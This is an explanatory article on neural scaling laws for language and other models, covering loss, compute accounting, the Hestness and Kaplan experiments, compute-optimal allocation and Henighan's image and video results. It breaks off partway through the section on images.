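# Neural scaling laws: how model loss falls with compute, data and parameters

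## What the law relates, and what it claims

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's prediction error to the size of the network, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used to train it. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers through repeated small corrections. Researchers have fitted scaling laws to networks that handle speech, images and video, but the best-known ones describe language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The error of these models falls smoothly but slowly as size, data and computation grow over many orders of magnitude.

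Developers use the laws mainly for planning. They can usually afford to train a very large model only once, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) notes, so they train a series of small ones, fit a curve to the results and use it to choose the size and training data of the large one. Forecasters also use the curves as evidence about advanced AI, and their conclusions depend heavily on what exactly the curves establish.

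### Next-token prediction and the loss

Language models process text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the words in its collection of web pages averaged 1.4 tokens each. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training slightly adjusts the numbers in the model to raise the probability of the token that did come next.

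The loss (in full, the cross-entropy loss) measures how well the model does this. It is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right one:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Suppose a model is given "The" and must predict the rest of "The dog chased the cat." The sum below uses invented probabilities and treats each word as one token.

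| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| chased | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| cat | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| . | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Average (the loss) | | 2.03 |

The loss would be 0 for a model that was certain of every correct token, and 10.8 for one that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens. If the model had given "cat" a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.20, the loss would have dropped by 0.14, even if "cat" was already its best guess. In practice, researchers average over far longer texts. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, set aside 660 million tokens for testing.

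Some papers report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Chang's university lecture slides, *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, give both formulas. The perplexity in the example is about 7.6, so the model's uncertainty was on average that of a random choice among seven or eight equally likely tokens. Losses are measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Loss per token also depends on how the text is split into tokens, so two losses are comparable only if the unit, the vocabulary and the test text are the same.

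### Parameters, data and compute

A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. The quantity of training data, D, is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication.

These quantities are not independent. When a standard language model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Training then runs the calculation backwards to find out how each parameter should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, because at every layer the computer must work out both the correction to the parameters and the error signal to hand to the layer below. That adds 4 operations. The total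 is 6 operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6ND

OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so his figure equals 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

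The 6ND rule leaves out some smaller operations, mainly part of the computation that compares each token with earlier ones. Hoffmann and colleagues counted every operation for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. Some recent designs, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so for them N must count only the parameters used per token.

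C counts operations. It doesn't measure price or electricity use, so two laboratories can use the same C and pay very different amounts. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, calls C "logical compute", an abstraction that omits many details of how the operations are carried out.

### Power laws and the irreducible loss

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For loss and compute the simplest form is

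L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

where C₀ is a constant and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = α log C₀ − α log C, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. A pure power law is therefore a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, on which each equal step multiplies a quantity by ten. Kaplan and colleagues fitted laws of this kind to parameters, data and compute.

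A pure power law cannot hold for ever, because it sends the loss towards zero. After "The dog chased the", several nouns are reasonable, and no amount of training will reveal which one a particular writer chose. Kaplan and colleagues accepted that their lines would have to level off for this reason, though they saw no sign of it in their data. Later in the same year Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, used a form with a constant added:

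L(C) = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α

They named L∞ the irreducible loss and the rest the reducible loss. On their interpretation L∞ estimates the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability that is really there, while the reducible loss measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the true ones. This holds only if an infinitely large network with unlimited data would match the data exactly, which they assumed. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote a version with model size and data as separate inputs:

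L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss of an ideal predictor, the term in N is the loss added by using a finite network, and the term in D is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text.

With the constant L∞ included, the total loss bends on logarithmic axes and flattens out. The reducible loss, L − L∞, follows the straight line instead, as Zhao (2026) shows in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. Researchers cannot observe L∞ directly, so they estimate it in the same fit as the exponent, and Zhao warns that an error in the constant can distort the exponent too. The two curves below illustrate this problem with invented numbers. Both start from a loss of 3, but one is a pure power law with an exponent of 0.05, while the other has an irreducible loss of 1 and an exponent of 0.08.

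| Compute, as a multiple of the start | Pure power law | With an irreducible loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | 1.96 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.19 | 1.46 |

The curves are hard to tell apart using data from only the first hundredfold increase, but far outside that range they differ by more than a quarter of a nat.

### The arithmetic of a small exponent

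Kaplan and colleagues estimated the exponent for compute at about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and doubling the compute cuts it by 3.4%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰).

The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), argues that the usual charts obscure how slowly loss falls as compute grows. In Kaplan and colleagues' chart of loss against compute, the line runs from corner to corner and looks steep, but loss falls only from 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold. He concludes that the laws demonstrate "poor but predictable scaling". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he added that halving the loss again would take another millionfold increase in compute, and that the halving after that would probably be out of reach.

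Ord's arithmetic is right for a pure power law, but whether the scaling is poor depends partly on the measure used. A fall in loss from 3.00 to 2.67 is an 11% reduction, but it lowers perplexity by 28%, from 20.1 to 14.5. Neither percentage measures how useful the improvement is. Ord himself notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the model before, and that each was a very perceptible advance, though with an exponent of 0.05 a 70-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about a fifth.

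The exponent also helps check claims about progress. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. By Ord's figures, compute grew about 75-fold, which is far too little to halve the loss at the rate the exponent gives. Branwen seems to have mixed units, since the 3.3 is in bits and the formula behind the 1.73 gives nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss is 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter.

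### Fit, prediction and new abilities

People who cite scaling laws often conflate three claims: that the curve fits the models already trained, that it predicts the loss of larger ones, and that falling loss brings new abilities. Evidence for one may not support the others.

The fit is the easiest claim to check. It holds for a family of models with the same architecture, mixture of data, training method and tokens, so Zhao cautions that "law" here means a regularity within a set of experiments, not a law of physics. The fit also depends on the analyst's choices. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed the literature and found that papers differ in the equation they fit, how they train their models and how they search for the best-fitting curve. Any of these differences can change the resulting law, and published studies disagree even on practical matters such as how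 many tokens to use per parameter.

The laws are useful because they can predict loss. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas describe a scaling law as a way to predict the loss of a target model from models that are easier to train. To study how best to do this, they gathered the losses of 485 published models and used them to estimate more than 1,000 laws. A natural way to test a law is to fit the curve to small runs and compare its predictions with the largest runs, which are held back from the fit. A curve that passes can still fail at the next size up, because loss depends on more than N, D and C. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a blog post on pretraining (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data), notes that what a model learns also depends on how well signals pass through the network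 numerically and how cleanly the training method can turn data into corrections. Engineers presumably have to keep both in order at every size to get a smooth curve.

How loss relates to abilities is a separate question, which Kaplan and colleagues left open. They compared the loss to the growth of an economy, whose smooth total does not show which technologies produced it. Zhao adds that a score with a pass mark can jump while the loss falls smoothly, and that the jump may come from the scoring method rather than from a sudden change in the model.

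Branwen's essay argues that the link must exist, at least eventually. Encoding text without any information about its structure takes 8 bits per character. Using letter frequencies reduces this to around 5 bits, and using words and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, generated sentences start to make sense. The remaining errors are rare and hard to remove. Getting a person's pronouns right saves less than 0.02 bits per character, and keeping track of whether someone in the story is alive or dead saves far less. People achieve about 0.7 bits, and Branwen argues that a model that matched them would have had to learn the reasoning people rely on.

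This argument is about an endpoint, and Branwen listed reasons a model might never reach it. Training might need more text than exists, or impossibly large networks, or the model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. He thought GPT-3 had largely settled these doubts. But when he extrapolated that a successor's loss would be about 30% lower, he said he did not know what new capabilities that would bring and knew of nobody who did.

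### The scaling hypothesis

The "scaling hypothesis" is a much larger claim than any scaling law. In Branwen's strong version, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train ever larger networks with it, and increasingly sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Scale would then be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the breadth of human intelligence. In the weak version, which he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, AGI also needs the right algorithms, which people must invent piece by piece, though each piece can itself scale. According to Ord's essay for Forethought, most researchers before the 2020s thought it was simplistic to believe that scale alone was enough.

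A scaling law relates loss to resources and has no term for intelligence, so someone can consistently accept the law and reject the hypothesis. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports on people who have left leading AI companies to build something else. Some of them doubt that the structure of language models can ever represent the world as people do, while others blame the way the models learn. Someone could also keep believing the strong version of the hypothesis if the loss of today's networks stopped falling, by arguing that a better architecture would scale further. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute with a loss curve.

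### Kinds of evidence

Most of the evidence comes from training experiments, in which researchers train many models of different sizes and record the loss of each. These experiments establish the fit and the exponents within the range tested. Re-analyses of the published data check whether the fit was sound, and have changed some of the numbers. Theorists try to derive the power law from properties of the data or the network, which might explain where it should break down. The largest models, which only a few companies can afford to train, provide the hardest test of the law's predictions. Studies of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) examine whether models with lower loss give better answers. The scaling hypothesis goes beyond all of these measurements, and forecasts that rely on it need further assumptions about what general intelligence requires.

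## The first training experiments: Hestness et al. 2017 and Kaplan et al. 2020

Researchers plotted error against the amount of training data decades before today's language models. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) at Bell Labs trained a digit-recognition network on three sets of fewer than 60,000 images and fitted a power law with a constant floor to its errors. The fit closely predicted the network's error when trained on 60,000 images. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) tested methods for choosing between easily confused words on far more text than the million words that were usual at the time.

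Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu Research saw an apparent power law in Banko and Brill's results and looked for the same pattern across deep learning. Their paper, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), covers machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The experiments used roughly 50 years of processor time.

### Four domains at Baidu

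For each domain, the team chose a leading network design and a large data set. They shuffled the data and cut out training sets, starting with around 0.1% of the whole and making each set about twice as large as the one before. They scored every model on the same validation set, which shared no examples with the training sets.

A network that is too small for its data stops improving, so the team also had to find the right model size for each training set. They first searched over the number and width of layers on the smallest set. They used the best size there to project a size for the next set, then trained several candidates and kept the best. In most cases they also searched over learning rates (the size of each correction) and batch sizes. Each point on the final curve is therefore the lowest error they found for that amount of data.

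When the team held the size of a translation model fixed, its error followed a power law plus a constant, with an exponent of 0.36 for a 17-million-parameter network and 0.30 for a 48-million-parameter one. Choosing the best model for each quantity of data lowered the exponent to about 0.13 and extended the range over which the error followed a power law.

The table gives the exponents for best-fit models. The last column, 2^(1/exponent), is the factor by which the data would have to grow to halve the error if the line continued. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. A recurrent highway network works similarly but has a different internal structure.

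| Task | Network | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | LSTM with attention | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Language, word by word | LSTM | Loss | 0.066 | 36,000 times |
| Language, word by word | Recurrent highway network | Loss | 0.070 | 20,000 times |
| Language, character by character | Recurrent highway network | Loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
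| Image classification | ResNet | Wrong first guess | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Image classification | ResNet | Loss | 0.350 | 7 times |
| Speech recognition | Deep Speech 2 | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Speech recognition | Attention model | Wrong characters | 0.296 | 10 times |

Most earlier theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. At 0.5, four times the data would halve the error. Hestness and colleagues could not explain why their exponents were so much smaller, or why language improved so much more slowly than images or speech. Part of the reason may be that their fitted curves have no constant for irreducible loss, which tends to make the exponent for text too small.

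Hestness et al. divided the learning curve into three regions. In the first, models have too little data to do better than guessing. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this region ended at roughly 25 images per class. The second is the power-law region. In the third, the curve should flatten at an irreducible error, partly because of faults such as mislabelled examples. They saw this floor only in toy problems. Some of their speech models levelled off, at around 170 hours of audio for a network of 1.7 million parameters and 860 hours for one of 6 million. Model size was the limit in these cases, because larger networks kept improving.

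The largest training sets were also a problem, because their errors tended to lie above the line. In word-level language modelling, this began at 10% of the data set. The researchers attributed it to poor tuning, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. They were probably right, since large models are harder to train. But they searched hardest for better settings where the points had left the line, so the curve is straight partly because they expected it to be.

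### Whether a better design changes the slope

Hestness and colleagues found that better model designs lowered the loss curve without making it steeper. Two-layer LSTMs had about 1.5% less error than four-layer ones, but as data grew, both improved at the same rate. Recurrent highway networks had nearly the same slope. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into corrections, also barely affected the slope. For character models, the Adam optimiser gave a loss about 5% lower than plain stochastic gradient descent, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.094.

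Lowering the curve without steepening it has the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed factor. At an exponent of 0.095, a 5% lower loss is equivalent to about 1.7 times the data, whether the training set is small or large. With a steeper curve, the equivalent factor increases as the training set grows. If designs only ever shift the curve, researchers can compare them with little compute on small data sets, as the Baidu team suggested.

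Their language models were all recurrent, however. The main alternative is the transformer, a 2017 design in which the calculation for each token can draw directly on all the tokens before it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent model, at up to 29 million parameters and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. When they removed the main improvements made to transformers since 2017, the slope hardly changed. On this evidence, the Baidu finding holds for most refinements but not for the move from recurrent models to transformers, the most important design change of the period.

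More recent papers disagree about how often such exceptions occur. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the exponents are the same for a broad class of networks, while the data, architecture and training settings affect only the coefficients. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report a steeper curve for transformers that gain layers during training. A standard transformer needed 1.55 times the compute of their best design at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times at 1.2 × 10²¹, and they project 2.7 times at 10²⁵. They tested the fit with a run that used eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and the loss matched the prediction. Still, an advantage that less than doubles over a hundred-thousandfold increase in compute is hard to distinguish from a constant advantage measured with a small error.

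Researchers also disagree about whether the choice of optimiser affects the scaling exponent. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) used random-feature regression, a simplified model that theorists often study in place of a full network. They obtained an exponent of about 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent and 0.31 with a more elaborate method. They leave open whether anything similar happens in large language models. Gundlach and colleagues found no such effect when they compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent in small transformers.

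### Kaplan et al.: three laws for one kind of model

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues studied only language, but varied many factors besides the amount of data. They trained mostly transformers on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma, the site's measure of approval. The collection contains about 23 billion tokens, and they also trained on subsets as small as 22 million tokens. A standard run made 250,000 updates with 524,288 tokens each, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or about six passes through the full collection.

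Kaplan et al. trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The embedding table stores the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, and in small models it has more parameters than the rest of the model. For example, a transformer with 768 other parameters could have one layer of width 8, and its table for 50,257 tokens would hold about 400,000 numbers. When the researchers counted embeddings, loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size, but models of different depths fell on one line once embeddings were excluded.

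They measured the effect of each quantity while trying to make sure that the other two were not holding the model back.

| Quantity | How they measured its effect | Fitted law | Fall in loss for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | Trained models of many sizes almost to convergence on all of WebText2 | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% |
| Data, D | Trained a 36-layer model on parts of WebText2 and stopped when test loss stopped falling | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% |
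| Compute, C (petaflop/s-days) | Found the best model size for each budget, then corrected for batch size | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% |

Only the exponents carry over to other settings, since the large constants depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. A power law fitted much better than alternatives such as a logarithm. The researchers excluded one-layer models from the fits for N and C because the step from one layer to two makes a visible lump in the data. They also excluded the largest models from the fit for N because these had not fully converged. They report that including the excluded models changes the fit for N very little.

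### A formula for size and data together

In practice a developer can run short of parameters and data at once. Kaplan and colleagues combined the two laws in one formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

They chose this form for three reasons. First, changing the vocabulary should multiply the loss by a constant, which the formula can absorb into N_c and D_c. Second, the formula must reduce to the law for N alone when data is unlimited, and to the law for D alone when the model is unlimited. Third, overfitting, where a model learns accidents of its training data that do not hold for other text, should come from random variation in the data, which shrinks in proportion to 1/D for a large data set. They therefore wanted a formula that could be expanded in whole powers of 1/D, which is why D and N enter it differently. They admitted that this third argument was weaker than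 the other two, and relied mainly on how well the formula fit the data.

The fit gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. These values imply the following losses:

| Parameters | 220 million tokens | 2.2 billion tokens | 22 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.49 | 3.32 | 3.29 |
| 100 million | 3.28 | 2.87 | 2.77 |
| 1 billion | 3.22 | 2.62 | 2.37 |

Going from 100 million parameters to 1 billion lowers the loss by only 0.06 with 220 million tokens, but by 0.40 with 22 billion tokens. A hundred times more data also lowers the loss only slightly for the smallest model in the table.

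The loss added by a shortage of data depends on the ratio N^0.74 / D, so a model eight times larger needs only about five times the data to keep that added loss constant. By this rule, WebText2 was just large enough for a model with a billion parameters. The formula failed for the smallest training set, of about 22 million tokens, where one pass through the data took only 40 updates. The researchers did not adjust regularisation, the techniques that limit overfitting, as they changed N and D, and tuning it better could have altered the result.

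### Shape, other texts and other networks

At a fixed number of parameters, the proportions of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600, the shape of the largest GPT-2. Only networks with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions clearly departed from the trend. Shape still matters in practice, because at a compute exponent of 0.050, lowering the loss by 3% takes about 1.8 times the compute.

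The models also improved on texts unlike their training data. Kaplan and colleagues tested them on books, Wikipedia and general web pages, and the loss fell almost in parallel with the loss on WebText2, at a slightly higher level. A model's loss on these other texts depended on how well it did on WebText2. Its depth and how close it was to the end of training made no difference.

LSTMs trained on the same data predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. This suggests that transformers do better because they make better use of a long context. Chen and colleagues interpret the comparison as a difference in exponents, which agrees with later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. The 2020 study also tested transformers that reuse layers. These performed slightly better than standard transformers with the same number of parameters,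 but slightly worse than those using the same compute.

### Critical batch size

At each training step, the computer processes a batch of tokens, averages the corrections they imply and updates the parameters once. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described how the best batch size depends on the noise in these corrections. Doubling a small batch roughly halves the number of steps needed, because a small batch estimates the right correction poorly, but a very large batch already gives almost exactly the right correction, so doubling it mostly wastes computation. The benefit of doubling starts to shrink roughly at the batch size where the noise in the averaged correction is as large as the correction itself.

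For a given target loss, the number of steps S and the number of examples E obey a simple relation:

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

Here S_min is the fewest steps that could reach the target, which requires very large batches, and E_min is the fewest examples, which requires very small ones. The critical batch size is E_min / S_min. A run at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and examples, a reasonable compromise between time and compute.

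Kaplan and colleagues confirmed that the critical batch size for transformers depends on the loss and not directly on model size. It approximately doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. Most of their runs had used a fixed batch of 524,288 tokens, which by their formula is the critical batch size at a loss of about 3.5. Small models' loss stays higher, so their critical batch size is smaller and the fixed batch wasted compute. The researchers calculated how much compute each run would have needed with a very small batch, without retraining the models. This correction lowered the exponent for compute from 0.057 to 0.050.

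Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of data and, in agreement with the 2020 study, depends little on model size. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, questions whether the noise in the corrections is a reliable estimate of the critical batch size. That objection applies less to the 2020 study, which measured the critical batch size directly and used the noise only as a check.

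### What ten times the compute buys

A developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and a longer run. To find the best division, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss during training as a function of model size and number of steps:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

S is the number of steps after the correction for batch size, and S_c is about 2,100. The first term is the loss the model would reach if it trained forever, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. Since C = 6 × N × B × S, where B is the batch size in tokens, a larger model gets fewer steps on the same compute budget. The first term then shrinks while the second grows. Their sum is smallest when 0.077 times the first term equals 0.76 times the second, so the second should be about a tenth of the first.

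Compute-efficient training therefore stops when the loss is about 10% above the value it would reach with further training. Researchers at the time usually trained until the loss was perhaps within 2% of that value. By the formula, a model 2.7 times larger that stops early reaches the same loss with 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute.

The same equation explains why most of a larger budget should go to size. Suppose the model grows tenfold:

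1. The first term falls by 16%.
2. To stay at a tenth of the first, the second term must also fall by 16%. Its exponent is large, so 1.26 times as many steps are enough.
3. The total loss is now 16% lower, which raises the critical batch size about 2.3 times.
4. Compute has grown by 10 × 1.26 × 2.3, or about 29 times.

A tenfold increase in size for a 29-fold increase in compute means that N grows as C^0.68. Kaplan and colleagues give 0.71 for this prediction, and the difference probably comes from rounding in the published exponents. They also found the best size directly, by checking which of their models had the lowest loss at each level of compute. That gave C^0.73, the figure they adopted. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the quantity of data, D, must grow as C^0.27.

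Ten times the compute thus buys a model 5.4 times larger (10^0.73) and 1.9 times as much data (10^0.27). Nearly all of the extra data goes into larger batches, which grow 1.7-fold, while the number of steps rises by only 7%. The reward is an 11% lower loss. With the constants in the paper, the advice is as follows:

| Minimum compute (petaflop/s-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
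|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 15 |
| 10 | 7 billion | 37 billion | 5.3 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 200 billion | 130 billion | 0.6 |

A run at the critical batch size uses twice the compute listed in the first column. Only the first row lies within the range of models the researchers trained.

The best model size is also hard to locate precisely. By Kaplan and colleagues' own formula, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20% more compute. This tolerance is convenient for developers, but it also means that a small bias in the measurements can move the estimated best size a long way, and an error in the exponent matters more the further the trend is extrapolated. OpenAI relied on the advice when it trained GPT-3 later that year. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow about equally. Gundlach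 and colleagues list the use of small models, the omission of embeddings from the parameter count and a poorly chosen start to the training schedule among the causes of the earlier error.

### The predicted breakdown

Kaplan and colleagues argued that their laws could not all hold indefinitely, both because text has an irreducible loss and because two of the laws eventually contradict each other. If data grows with compute C only as C^0.27, the data law lets the loss fall only about as fast as C^−0.03, while the compute law predicts that it falls as C^−0.05. At some point the compute law must predict a lower loss than is possible with the available data.

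The two lines cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. The researchers warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. They expected their laws to fail at or before this point. They conjectured that a model there might have extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

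Kaplan and colleagues described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away. In the same year, GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, within a factor of three of the compute at the crossing. But much of the contradiction came from the allocation rule. If data grows as C^0.5, as Hoffmann and colleagues later advised, the law for data allows the loss to fall as C^−0.048, almost as fast as the law for compute requires, and the crossing moves much further out. This also removes most of the support for the conjecture about the entropy of text.

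### The reach of a sweep of small models

Within the range it covers, a sweep can show that loss changes smoothly, that a power law fits better than a logarithm, and that the number of parameters matters more than the model's proportions. Hestness and colleagues also recommended using the curve to spot faulty runs, because a point well above it often means that something is wrong with the training.

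Small errors in the slope cause large errors in predictions beyond the measured range. Suppose the settings in a sweep suit small models perfectly but raise the largest model's loss by 3%, and the sweep covers a thousandfold range of compute. A true exponent of 0.050 would then appear as about 0.046, and the estimated compute needed to halve the loss would rise from a million times the original amount to nearly four million times.

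Errors of this kind are plausible in the 2020 study. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have tuned some important setting, such as the initial values of the parameters. They also noted that short runs may benefit from a higher learning rate, which they had not tried. This especially affects the allocation advice, which recommends short runs. Two runs that differed only in their random starting point could end 0.02 to 0.05 apart in loss, so small differences between single runs could be due to chance.

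The best protection is to test the fitted formula on larger runs left out of the fit. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) recommends this for learning curves in general, because a formula can overfit a handful of points. Cortes and colleagues did this as early as 1993.

A sweep of one design also cannot show which design will be best at a larger scale. Cortes and colleagues warned that the curves of two classifiers can cross, so the one that does better on 10,000 examples can do worse on the full data set. Viering and Loog found in their review that learning curves take many shapes, that no single formula fits them all, and that some learners get worse with more data. The smooth curves of 2017 and 2020 are therefore findings about the networks and data in those experiments, and could not have been assumed in advance.

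Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their scaling laws, and said that this made it difficult to know when to trust the laws. They expected similar laws for images, audio and video, but because they had results only from text, they could not tell which of their findings came from the structure of language.

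## The same experiments on images, video and mathematics: Henighan et al. 2020

Nine months after Kaplan and colleagues' study of text, many of the same OpenAI researchers tested whether its laws held for other data. Henighan and colleagues trained transformers on images, video, captioned images and mathematical problems. They changed the networks only slightly between domains, which makes it easier to attribute differences in the results to the data.

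### Turning pictures and problems into tokens

A transformer can predict anything that researchers can write as a sequence of tokens. Henighan et al. shrank about 100 million web images to 8, 16 or 32 pixels a side. Each pixel became three tokens, one each for its red, green and blue values, which range from 0 to 255. A separate network first compressed larger images and video frames, 64 pixels a side, each into a shorter list of codes. In the captioned set, each 32-pixel image came with a caption of 128 tokens. A program generated the mathematical problems, in subjects such as algebra, arithmetic and calculus, and the models predicted the answers one character at a time.

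The image, video and mathematics models had between about 12,000 and 3.2 billion parameters, although the team did not train the largest size in every domain. In all the new domains, the loss followed a power law plus a constant. The table lists the fits for compute and, for comparison, the text results from GPT-3 and from Kaplan and colleagues.

| Data | Tokens per example | Irreducible loss (nats per token) | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | Growth of the best model size |
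|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 | 192 | 3.13 | 0.19 | 38 times | C^0.64 |
| Images, 16 × 16 | 768 | 2.64 | 0.16 | 76 times | C^0.75 |
| Images, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 2.21 | 0.10 | 1,000 times | C^0.65 |
| Images, 64 × 64, compressed | 256 | 4.09 | 0.11 | 540 times | C^0.64 |
| Images, 64 × 64, less compressed | 1,024 | 3.17 | 0.12 | 320 times | C^0.70 |
| Video, 16 frames, compressed | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 140 times | C^0.71 |
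| Caption followed by image | 3,200 | 1.93 | 0.15 | 100 times | C^0.70 |
| Mathematics, harder problems | varies | 0.14 | 0.17 | 59 times | C^0.69 |
| Text | varies | none fitted | 0.048 | 1.9 million times (whole loss) | C^0.73 |

For the same photographs, the exponent fell from 0.19 to 0.10 as the resolution rose. Loss appears to fall far more slowly for text than for the other kinds of data, partly because the formula fitted to text has no constant term. The term was left out because even GPT-3's losses gave no usable estimate of it.

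Henighan and colleagues also tracked the loss on each of a thousand test images. As the models grew, the loss on nearly every image followed a smooth power law plus a constant. Only the smallest models broke from the overall trend, doing worse than the fits predicted on video and larger images. The team suspected that a network with about 10,000 parameters has difficulty processing a sequence thousands of tokens long.

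### Entropy and distance from the true distribution

The reading of the constant as the entropy of the data rests on an identity from information theory. Suppose P(x) is the true probability of an image x and Q(x) is the probability that the model gives it. The average loss over images drawn from P splits exactly into two parts:

E[ln 1/Q(x)] = E[ln 1/P(x)] + E[ln P(x)/Q(x)]

The first part is the entropy, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The team assumes that a transformer could match P exactly in the limit, which makes the entropy the irreducible loss and the divergence the reducible loss.

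For 8 × 8 images, the fitted loss per image is

L(C) = 602 + (1,900 / C)^0.19 nats

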